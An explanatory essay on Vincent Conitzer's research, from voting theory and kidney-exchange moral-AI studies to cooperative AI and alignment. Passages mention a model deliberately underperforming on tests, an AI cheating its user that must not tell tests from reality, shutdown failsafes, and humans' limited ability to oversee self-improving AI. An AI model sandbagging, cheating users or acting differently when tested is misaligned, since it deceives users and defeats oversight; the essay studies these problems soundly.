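# Vincent Conitzer's move from mechanism design to moral AI, cooperative AI and alignment

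## Conitzer's original field and his statements on AI risk since 2016

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, first became known for his work in computational social choice and mechanism design. He has since worked on moral decision-making by AI systems, cooperation between AI agents, and alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with what people want or value. His public statements about AI risk have also changed. In 2016 he thought human-like AI was probably decades off. By 2025 he was asking whether people could give sensible instructions to an AI as far above them as they are above ants. His move into these areas may reflect a change of mind, or he may mostly be applying the same tools to new problems.

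### Voting rules and their limits

Social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. Its basic object is the voting rule, which takes each voter's ranking of the candidates and returns a winner or a collective ranking. The plurality rule counts only first places. The Borda rule awards points by position. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Computational social choice studies these rules with tools from computer science, such as algorithms and complexity theory.

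Combining rankings by majority vote can produce a cycle, even when each voter's ranking is coherent. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking. He proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship, a rule that copies the ranking of one fixed voter, meets two conditions. Unanimity requires that if every voter puts A above B, the collective ranking does too. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective order of A and B depend only on how each voter orders those two.

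Plurality fails independence. For example, four voters might rank A over B over C, four B over A over C, and one C over B over A, with ties broken alphabetically. A and B tie with four first places each, so A wins. If C withdraws, B wins five to four, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and B.

In the same election, C's lone supporter, who prefers B to A, can make B win by pretending to like B best. A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain from such strategic voting, that is, by misreporting their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, and under which at least three candidates could win, must be a dictatorship if it is strategy-proof. Under any other rule of this kind, some voter can gain by misreporting in at least one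 election, though not necessarily in every election.

Both theorems allow voters to rank the options in any order, and their conclusions can fail when preferences have more structure. Economists call preferences single-peaked when the options lie on a line, like the size of a budget, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite. Choosing the median favourite is then strategy-proof, because a voter who misreports can only push the median further from their own favourite.

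Money offers another solution, and much of mechanism design relies on it. Mechanism design is the design of rules, such as auctions or voting rules, so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever the others bid. A bidder who values the item at $100 cannot lower the price by bidding less, and risks losing the item when they could have bought it for less than $100. Bidding more changes the result only if a rival has bid over $100, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to them.

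Mechanism design has recently attracted wider interest among people who worry about AI. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026) relays the case for using it on AI agents whose inner workings nobody fully understands. In one proposal, the economist Stephen Morris and colleagues would reward a model for how well its answers predict those of a second model, to reduce its incentive to underperform deliberately on tests.

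### Conitzer's early results

Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that voters can sometimes benefit from lying about their preferences, but not that they can work out which lie to tell. Conitzer studied this problem with his doctoral advisor Tuomas Sandholm and the computer scientist Jérôme Lang in a 2007 paper, *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* They considered coalitions of voters whose votes carry different weights. Under plurality, the coalition's task is trivial because all its members can simply vote for the candidate it wants to elect. Under the Borda rule, the task is NP-hard with as few as three candidates, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This gives only limited protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and a typical election may still be easy to manipulate.

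Another paper, from 2008, deals with people who vote more than once under different names, which is easy on the internet. Conitzer had already shown, in a paper he wrote alone, that if extra votes cost nothing, a rule under which no one gains by casting them can hardly respond to what voters want. He and Liad Wagman instead assumed that each extra vote costs the cheater something, and found the best such rule for two alternatives. As the number of voters grows, the probability that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches one. The result is much less encouraging when cheaters can share the costs.

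Conitzer also worked on vote elicitation, the problem of learning people's preferences without asking them to rank everything. Recovering a voter's full ranking of *m* candidates by asking them to compare pairs generally takes on the order of *m* log *m* questions. In a 2009 paper, Conitzer showed that a number proportional to *m* is enough when the candidates lie along a line in a known order and the voter's preferences are single-peaked. A short search finds the voter's favourite. The candidates on each side are already ranked by how close they are to the favourite, so the remaining questions are needed only to merge the two lists.

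These papers are about what a designer can achieve when voters and bidders act strategically on fixed preferences. They do not cover whether those preferences are good, a question Conitzer had to address in his later work on morality.

### Career

Conitzer received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon in 2006 with a dissertation on the computational aspects of preference aggregation. He went straight to Duke University, which promoted him directly from assistant to full professor in 2011. By then he also held a post in economics, and in 2015 he became a professor of philosophy as well. That year he published three papers on the Sleeping Beauty problem or closely related questions. The problem is a puzzle about what a person should believe after losing track of time. His interest in philosophy was well established before he made the statements on AI risk below.

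In February 2021 Conitzer joined the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford as its Head of Technical AI Engagement. The University of Oxford's *AI AND DEMOCRACY EVENT LAUNCHES INSTITUTE FOR ETHICS IN AI* (2021) described his recent work as addressing how people should collectively decide on the objectives of AI systems and whether to think of such systems as agents at all. He explained in Pembroke College's *Professor Vincent Conitzer* that the post was part-time, for the summers. It has probably ended, since *Vincent Conitzer* on the careers website AcademicJobs dates it from 2021 to 2026, and the Institute's *Institute team* did not list him in August 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer* still listed the post as current in May 2026, but such profiles are often out of date.

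In the fall of 2022, Conitzer returned to Carnegie Mellon for his main job, directing the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which studies how AI agents can cooperate with each other and with people.

### Statements on AI risk, 2016 to 2025

In 2016 Conitzer held a grant for research on moral AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. That September, Kumar (2016) profiled him for the institute in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, drawing on an interview with the website Futurism. The profile's most dismissive line, that rogue AI wiping out humanity was not a viable threat and would not be for a very long time, is a paraphrase. Conitzer's quoted words are milder. He said that "true AI", as flexible and able to abstract as people are, was "quite far away", but added that for computer scientists a distant prospect might mean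 "maybe just on the order of decades", and that it made sense to think about it somewhat ahead of time.

Conitzer focused on programs that already made morally loaded choices. His example was a self-driving car that must either hit the car in front or swerve and perhaps hurt a pedestrian. He pointed out that this trade-off does not require superintelligent AI. Still, the project's summary included the hope that the work would help future, highly advanced systems act ethically. So even in 2016 he treated advanced AI as a real if remote prospect, and he was receiving money from a programme for AI safety research.

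The often-repeated description of Conitzer as an optimist goes back to a February 2022 interview in Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. He discussed a broad set of issues, including bias, autonomous weapons and systems more intelligent than humans. "It does keep me up at night sometimes," he said, explaining that this was because he thought people could tackle the issues and get better outcomes. He was optimistic about what research could do, but did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. He also worried that independent AI systems, which seldom interacted at the time, would do so far more in the future.

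In the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer explained why he cares about existential safety. The statement is undated, but it mentions his directing FOCAL, so it dates from 2022 or later. His main concern was that AI systems would increasingly deal with each other directly, with little chance for people to step in. If each stubbornly pursues its own objectives, he wrote, all may end up far worse off than if they had cooperated. He described the danger in terms of game theory, as a bad outcome that no party wants, and did not mention extinction, superintelligence or machines that turn on their makers.

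Conitzer (2023) gave examples in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk that December. Two Amazon booksellers had used programs to price the same book about flies. One kept its price just below the competitor's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the competitor's, so each round of updates raised both prices by roughly a quarter, until one reached about $24 million. Interacting trading algorithms had a similar effect on the stock market in the flash crash of 2010. Conitzer feared similar surprises in the electrical grid, cybersecurity and warfare, and concluded that "aligning individual AI systems is not enough". These examples show that simple programs can produce runaway results together. They are weaker evidence about capable agents, which might recognize that such a price is unreasonable.

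Journalists meanwhile asked him about chatbots, and he emphasized how little anyone understood them. Carnegie Mellon University's collection of his press quotations includes his remark to *Fortune* in January 2025 that "our understanding of generative AI is still limited". Around the same time, he told *TechCrunch* that he was struck by the contrast between the models' spectacular progress on mathematical benchmarks and their continuing failures on simple commonsense problems, but he made no forecast.

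### Superintelligence, ants and dogs

Conitzer's fullest account of his thinking about very advanced AI is *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter that he had put online by August 2025 and that was published in a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. He assumes that a superintelligent AI would obey humans, which is usually the point in question, and asks whether they could tell it anything useful. No human can give an example of an option that humans could never conceive of, so he imagines ants that have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

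In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. The humans never develop science, so they do not know what to do when a disease strikes the ants. Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. Humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters set up anteater farms, which the ants could not have foreseen and cannot understand afterwards. Humans who may only pass on information cannot explain infection to an ant, and those who may take only actions that ants would recognise cannot use an antifungal. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be ants.

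The conclusion depends on a demanding definition of alignment, in which humans must do what the ants want by the ants' own concepts. Much of the argument no longer applies if it is enough for humans to look after the ants well. The conclusion also depends on whether humans would be like ants to a superior intelligence. People have language and science, and might understand such an intelligence with enough time and help. Conitzer considers this reply and is unsure how anyone could be confident of it. He points to quantum physics, which people still do not grasp intuitively after a century. But physicists who lack that intuition use the theory with great success, so the example also supports the reply.

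He does not dismiss current alignment research, but he suggests that much of it really concerns other kinds of AI, such as a system vastly better than people at engineering but worse at other things. Such systems might pose existential risks before superintelligence arrives. For superintelligence itself, he proposes that alignment may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. The term adapts a notion from complexity theory. He does not despair, because computer scientists who find that a problem is NP-complete still look for methods that solve it reasonably well. He gives no dates, and it is hard to tell from the chapter whether his timeline has shortened since 2016, though his estimate of what could go wrong has clearly grown.

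In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown an AI's primary goal as a failsafe and asks when that would be wise.

By late 2026 Conitzer was calling this line of work "Conceptual Research on Safe AI", a label that appears beside FOCAL's on the title slide of his talk *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*. The slides quote from his forthcoming column on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build ever better successors. In the column, he imagines an AI that sincerely wants human feedback on its decisions, and compares it to an owner who asks a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can indicate whether dinner or the park should come first, but it has no useful opinion on the move and barely understands what has happened even afterwards. Just as the ants could not give good instructions in advance, the dog cannot correct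 a decision as it is carried out, which is a problem for any plan that relies on people to keep supervising an AI as it improves.

In the same slides, Conitzer announces a result much closer to his old field, with Sandholm again among the co-authors. Someone who wants to upset a coworker, and someone who fears that a coworker will try to upset them, may ask an AI assistant for the same list of tactics. The theorem, which Conitzer states informally, is that an assistant cannot simultaneously give maximal help to people with good intentions, withhold it from people with bad ones, and give advice that does not depend on who is asking. The method, which is Arrow's, is to write down conditions that each look reasonable and prove that no system can meet them all.

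## Teaching machines moral judgment: from surveys to kidney exchange

Conitzer's work on moral AI dates from at least 2015, when he won a $200,000 grant for a project called "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". He and his colleagues use "moral AI" to mean both AI that takes account of morally relevant features when it makes decisions and the study of how to build it. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced the grant. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the programme, which supported 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants.

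The project's premise was that most AI systems chose actions by their consequences alone. People also consider rights (such as privacy), roles (such as those within a family), past actions (such as promises) and intentions. Most people think it wrong to take a healthy patient's organs to save five others, even though more people would live. Conitzer, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the data scientist Jana Schaich Borg wanted to build these considerations into a machine. They also hoped people would notice their own biases by comparing their judgments with its output.

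### Game theory and learning from people

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) described two ways to do this. One was to extend game theory, with the trust game as the main example. Player 1 gets $100 and may hand back any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that part and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return some of the money to player 1. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 receives $150. If player 2 then returns $75, player 1 ends up with $125. Standard game theory predicts that neither player will give anything if both care only about their own money, because player 2 has no reason to return any and player 1 therefore has no reason to give any up. In experiments, people in both roles generally do give.

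Conitzer and colleagues thought it inadequate simply to assume that player 2 also cares about player 1's welfare, because what player 2 owes depends on what player 1 has just done. If the same $150 had reached player 2 by luck, few people would see a duty to share it. The analysis therefore has to determine what the players should want along with how they will play. Conitzer, Letchford and Jain had proposed a way to do this in 2008, seven years before the grant. Their method solves the game, adjusts each player's preferences in light of the solution, and solves it again. In the trust game, player 2 comes to want player 1 to get back at least what she gave.

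The method covers only games with two players who can both see everything that has happened. Game theory also has trouble distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. If a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it towards another, the two options look identical in a standard game tree, with one death on each branch. Conitzer and colleagues suggested marking one action at each decision as the passive one.

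The other route was machine learning. People judge a set of dilemmas, researchers describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, and an algorithm learns to predict the judgments. The team first tried this on existing short scenarios that people had rated from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). In slides with the same title as the paper, Conitzer (2017) showed one about a woman who throws a stapler at a colleague for snoring during her talk. The best algorithm, a recommender system like those that suggest films, predicted the rating correctly 55% of the time, as Kumar reported, compared with 20% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low bar, since always choosing the most common rating would probably beat 20% too. The team could not yet explain why people found something wrong, because it was still trying to interpret the features the algorithm had picked out.

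Conitzer could draw on his original field to deal with disagreement about morality. He and his colleagues suggested building a model of each person's moral values and holding a vote among the models. In 2015, he and other co-authors had asked, similarly, how a society should decide how many gallons of gasoline are as bad to use as one bag of landfill trash is to produce.

### The kidney exchange study

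The team's most complete attempt concerned kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Several countries already used algorithms to find the swaps, often with weights that a committee had chosen to favour some patients over others. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues derived such weights from ordinary people's moral judgments in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

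To decide which facts about a patient should matter, they first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name four attributes that morally ought to count in a kidney policy and four that ought not to. Workers named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Dependents came fourth with only 18 mentions, so the team kept the top three. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its total.

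Each attribute then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the only available kidney in each of the 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 comparisons.

The team turned these choices into weights with the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rate players from their wins and losses. The model gives each profile a score and estimates the chance that someone picks a profile with score *p* over one with score *q* as *p*/(*p* + *q*). Suppose 100 people compare three patients in pairs, and 63 prefer A to B, 72 prefer A to C and 58 prefer B to C. With A's score fixed at 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These scores predict that 64% prefer A to B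 (1/1.57), 71% prefer A to C and 59% prefer B to C. The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable scores have to account for three percentages.

The real survey gave these scores:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
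| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to the model, about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, but that does not mean saving the first patient is four times as important. Survey participants also were not asked to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. The team therefore used the scores only to break ties.

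The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, treating everyone alike. Even without scores, this is NP-hard when swaps can involve three or more pairs, and the team built on a method that Sandholm, Conitzer's doctoral advisor, had published with two colleagues in 2007. Among the matchings that help that many patients, the algorithm then picks the one with the highest total score. For example, one patient might have blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both, so the algorithm uses the scores to choose. If the choice is between one three-way swap and one two-way swap, it picks the three-way swap, whoever the patients are.

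Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times for each version of the algorithm. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, the rate was roughly the same for every profile, but when the algorithm used them to break ties, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Most of the difference was among the pairs that are hardest to match, which have either a type O patient, who can take a kidney only from a type O donor, or a type AB donor, who can give only to a type AB patient. For these pairs, breaking ties by score greatly changes the chance of a transplant.

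The team also tried scores that were nearly equal (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) but in the same order, and the results barely changed. The results therefore depend mostly on the order of the profiles, which can be found without the statistical model. Because everyone compared every pair, ranking the profiles by how often people chose them gives the same order. If each person's choices are consistent, this is the Borda rule, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

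Freedman and colleagues offered the study as a proof of concept and did not recommend using its weights. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part in any real version. Unlike the survey respondents, many of these participants would have a stake in the result. They might exaggerate their views to influence it, so strategic voting could become a problem again.

### Indecision and changes of mind

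Respondents to the kidney survey had to choose a patient, so McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, studied what happens when people do not have to. They gave 15 kidney choices to two groups, one of 62 people who could answer "flip a coin" and one of 60 who could not. The first group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers. Among people who had to choose, the more popular patients received 83% of the votes. In the group with the coin, they received 89% when coin flips were excluded and 77% when each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Neither way of counting reproduces the forced choices, and McElfresh and colleagues concluded that people sometimes flip a coin even when the two patients do not seem equal to them.

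In their example, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. This is a serious problem for the kidney algorithm, which used only the order of the profiles, so a preference that most people would rather not act on could count for as much as a strong one. Freedman and colleagues avoided the worst of this by using extreme contrasts, but a real exchange would have to deal with small differences.

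In a larger study, with 132 people in each group and 40 comparisons per person, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations of indecision. In one, people flip a coin when the two patients are close enough in value. In another, they flip it when both are deserving enough. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the first explanation fitted best for 29 and the second for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people are indecisive, did best for 30. These counts are rough because each person's model was based on only 20 answers, but no single explanation fits everyone.

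People also change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 kidney choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the layout changed. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in a second. In the second, people almost never changed their answers on the easy cases, but on the controversial ones they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Haste was probably not the cause, since the unusual answers took longer. People were least consistent when their own weights made the choice close, and those choices also reveal the most about how a person trades one attribute against another.

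Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person predicted the same choice in about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people did so in 73%. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because a model fitted to a single session is imprecise. Even for an artificial chooser who followed fixed rules perfectly, such models predicted the same choice only 89% of the time.

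A much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI helped to fund, followed 404 people through three to five sessions and trained AI models on their choices. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable people, the models also tended to get worse with time, which a constant level of random noise would not explain. Some other participants relied on fewer attributes in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they cared about. An AI should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what people care about, but Keswani and colleagues could not distinguish the two using choices alone.

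In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and why. Half used thresholds or other rules that do not fit a simple weighted sum. Some counted waiting time only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many.

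Participants also disagreed about why drinking matters. Some saw it as a clue to how the patient would treat the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for having damaged their health. In the earlier survey, both reasons would have counted against the heavy drinker. But only the second still counts against a patient who has since stopped drinking for good. It is about past conduct, as the duties in the trust game are, and a single weight for drinking cannot separate it from the first. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Most saw some use for AI in these decisions, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and under substantial human oversight.

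### The risk of preserving present prejudice

In the 2016 interview that Kumar drew on, Conitzer himself raised the objection that a machine that learned people's judgments perfectly would also learn their prejudices. He said the same tests would have produced much more racist and sexist answers a hundred years earlier, and that people a hundred years from now may find the present treatment of animals immoral. He saw a risk of "getting stuck at whatever our current level of moral development is".

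The 2017 paper offered two replies. Combining many people's views can cancel out individual mistakes, so the result may be better than any one person's judgment. Machine learning might also find moral principles that nobody had noticed. The first reply works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but the racism of 1916 was widely shared, so a vote would have reproduced it. The second reply is speculative, and none of the group's kidney studies supports it.

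As a more practical safeguard, Freedman and colleagues included only attributes that people accept as relevant. Most participants rejected race, so the algorithm did not use it. But Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that other attributes can carry the same bias. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed had this worry about criminal records, and others thought it unfair to penalise obesity caused by poverty or genes.

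Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong returned to the problem in their 2024 book for general readers, *Moral AI: And How We Get There*. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, recommended it as accessible and thorough. Conitzer outlined the book's method in a talk called *Moral AI*. Researchers ask people which features matter, refine the list, and have people judge cases in which the features conflict. They then correct the answers for bias, ignorance and inconsistency before they model each person and combine the models. The kidney study had no such correction. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg defended a similar method, also for kidneys, arguing that it helps people apply their own standards rather than imposing outside ones.

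This is a good answer for people who reject racial discrimination but whose choices show it anyway. It does much less about prejudices that people would defend on reflection, as many did in 1916. Correcting those would mean overruling the participants, which learning from people was supposed to avoid. Correcting for inconsistency is also difficult, because someone has to decide which of a person's two answers was the mistake.

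Freedman and colleagues recommended their approach mainly for narrow domains where it is clear what matters morally. Conitzer did not present learning from people as a solution for superintelligence either. In his slides on the book's safety chapter, he listed proposals that included telling a superintelligent system to learn what humans really want, and wrote that many of the proposals "seem problematic".

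## Cooperation between AI agents: the work of FOCAL

The moral AI studies concern a single system that decides for many people. FOCAL addresses Conitzer's main worry about AI, which is that systems each pursuing their own objectives may all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In a 2023 paper with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, which has the same title as his talk that year, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer used these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

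| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore does better by defecting either way, and so does player 2. If both defect, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

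Conitzer and Oesterheld's real-world example is again the 2010 flash crash, in which the Dow Jones index quickly lost about 9%, though they do not claim it was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Giving each AI nearly the right goal does not remove the problem. In another of their examples, two AIs jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about that overall quality. Each AI's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if both chose the same. When both choose 7, each gets 9. Either can then get 10 by dropping to 6, the other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is 0 for both. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but it would have the same effect on a scale of 700, because undercutting a tie by one step always gains 1. Conitzer (2024),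 in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, pointed out that standard reinforcement learning would also lead both agents to choose 0 if they cared only about their own payoffs.

Carnegie Mellon University announced two founding gifts for FOCAL in 2022. The Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel gave $3 million, and the Cooperative AI Foundation in London gave $500,000, its first major grant. In its list of grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes the aim as understanding how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure" between AI systems. Conitzer told the Future of Life Institute that the lab's research directions include:

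- designing preferences, beliefs and identities for AI
- open-source game theory, in which players can read each other's code, and commitments among several parties
- the foundations of learning among several agents
- the decision theory underlying game theory
- self-locating beliefs, which concern an agent's uncertainty about which copy of itself it is, or when it is acting

### Designing the players

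Game theorists usually attribute cooperation among people to repeated interaction. Suppose two players face the same dilemma over and over, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Suppose also that each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *g* of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *g*), while defecting now is worth 4 + *g*/(1 − *g*), so neither player gains by defecting if *g* is at least one-third.

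This works for AI agents too, but Conitzer and Oesterheld did not think it was enough. Some games, such as their example of nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation can also be brittle. In a 2015 study of players on a social network, Conitzer and Catherine Moon found that a gradual change in conditions could suddenly shrink the largest group able to sustain cooperation from everyone to no one.

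In *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2022) argued that AI agents may cooperate better if they do not resemble people. Designers can choose an agent's goals, make its code readable, run many copies of it, or let others simulate it before dealing with it. He acknowledged that many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs would no longer hold for such agents.

The main change from mechanism design is that the designer also shapes the agents. An auction designer chooses the rules but takes the bidders and their preferences as given. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, observed that economists generally do not argue about tastes, but that people who build AI have to decide what it will pursue. They also have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Self-driving cars that share software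 updates and data, for example, might count as one large agent or as many small ones. Designers could have each car put its own passengers first while sharing all its data, or have it treat everyone's safety equally while keeping its data private.

In the same paper, Conitzer called proposals for setting the goals of a superintelligence "intriguing thought experiments" that were hard to evaluate. He preferred to begin with restricted settings that lead to well-defined computational problems. He still wanted to use the methods of his old field to answer these new questions.

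The simplest case is an AI playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself. The two will probably make the same choice, say with probability *s*. An AI that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3*s* from cooperating and 4 − 3*s* from defecting, so it cooperates if *s* is above two-thirds. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, which most economists follow, this argument fails because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Conitzer has criticised evidential decision theory, but he thinks it may be partly right about AI agents that run the same algorithm.

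### Programs that read each other

Players can also cooperate without settling that dispute. Suppose each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who switches to a different program will face defection and get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The idea predates FOCAL and goes back to the 1980s.

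The equilibrium is fragile because the programs must match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagined two charitable funds run by AI, each with $10,000 to give. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent cleaning their own town's streets at 3. Each gets 3 per dollar if both spend on their own towns, but 4 if both give to global warming, because each also benefits from the other's donation. But funds with different causes will probably have different code, and any difference would make both programs defect. In his 2023 talk, Conitzer called cooperation through readable code "very theoretical" and probably very brittle.

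Oesterheld had already proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but every level has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain is about 100 levels long on average, and each level copies the cooperation of the one below, so both programs always cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 1.03 on average, compared with 3 if it cooperated. The two programs need not be identical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the method does not work well with more than two players, because each program would have to simulate several others and the simulations would multiply faster than they ended.

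### Simulating the other player

These programs can read each other at no cost. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which only one player can simulate the other and must pay to do so. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could hire an AI from a company called Bobble to manage it. An honest AI would earn $50,000, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble might have instructed the AI to cheat and take all $150,000 for the company. Alice expects this and doesn't hire the AI, so neither gains anything.

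Bobble then shares some of the code, which lets Alice pay $7,000 to run the AI in a test environment. If she always paid, Bobble would never cheat, but then she would have no reason to pay. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Testing therefore saves Alice $7,000 on average, exactly what it costs, so she is equally willing to test or to trust Bobble without testing. She tests five times out of six. Bobble earns $25,000 on average whether it is honest or cheats, since cheating brings in $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't test. Alice gains $16,250 on average. If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would test just as often, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time.

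Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can help both players in this way under three conditions:

- Lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. If that player could commit to an action first, both would be better off than in any equilibrium of the original game.
- Simulation is cheap enough.
- When the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, the simulated player does not care which one the simulator chooses.

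The game then has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. The theorem does not guarantee that they will play the better one, and Alice's walking away remains an equilibrium.

Without the first condition, simulation can hurt both players. In another example, two people could start a profitable business and keep the money in an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other person can easily simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the password holder refuses to start the business.

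The model also assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate, but in practice Bobble could hand over fake code or change the code afterwards. The AI must also be unable to tell a test from the real interaction, which Kovařík and colleagues expected to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. Formally, their model is closest to games in which one player commits to a strategy first, which Conitzer and Sandholm had written about in 2006.

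### Self-locating beliefs

Bobble decides in advance what its AI will do. An AI that makes its own decisions has a further problem, because it may be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrated this with the trust game from the work on moral AI. Suppose player 2 has just received $30 and must decide how much to return. Player 2 would rather keep everything if the game is real, but should return a good amount if player 1 is only running a simulation as a test, so that player 1 will hand over money in the real game.

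Player 2 therefore needs to know how likely it is to be the simulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether player 1 runs one simulation before the real game or none. Player 2 might be in a real game with no simulation before it, in the simulation, or in the real game after the simulation. Some philosophers treat these three situations as equally likely, so the chance of being the simulation is one-third. Others give each side of the coin a probability of one-half and split the simulation side's half equally between its two situations, so the chance is one-quarter. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem again, with a simulation in place of the extra awakening.

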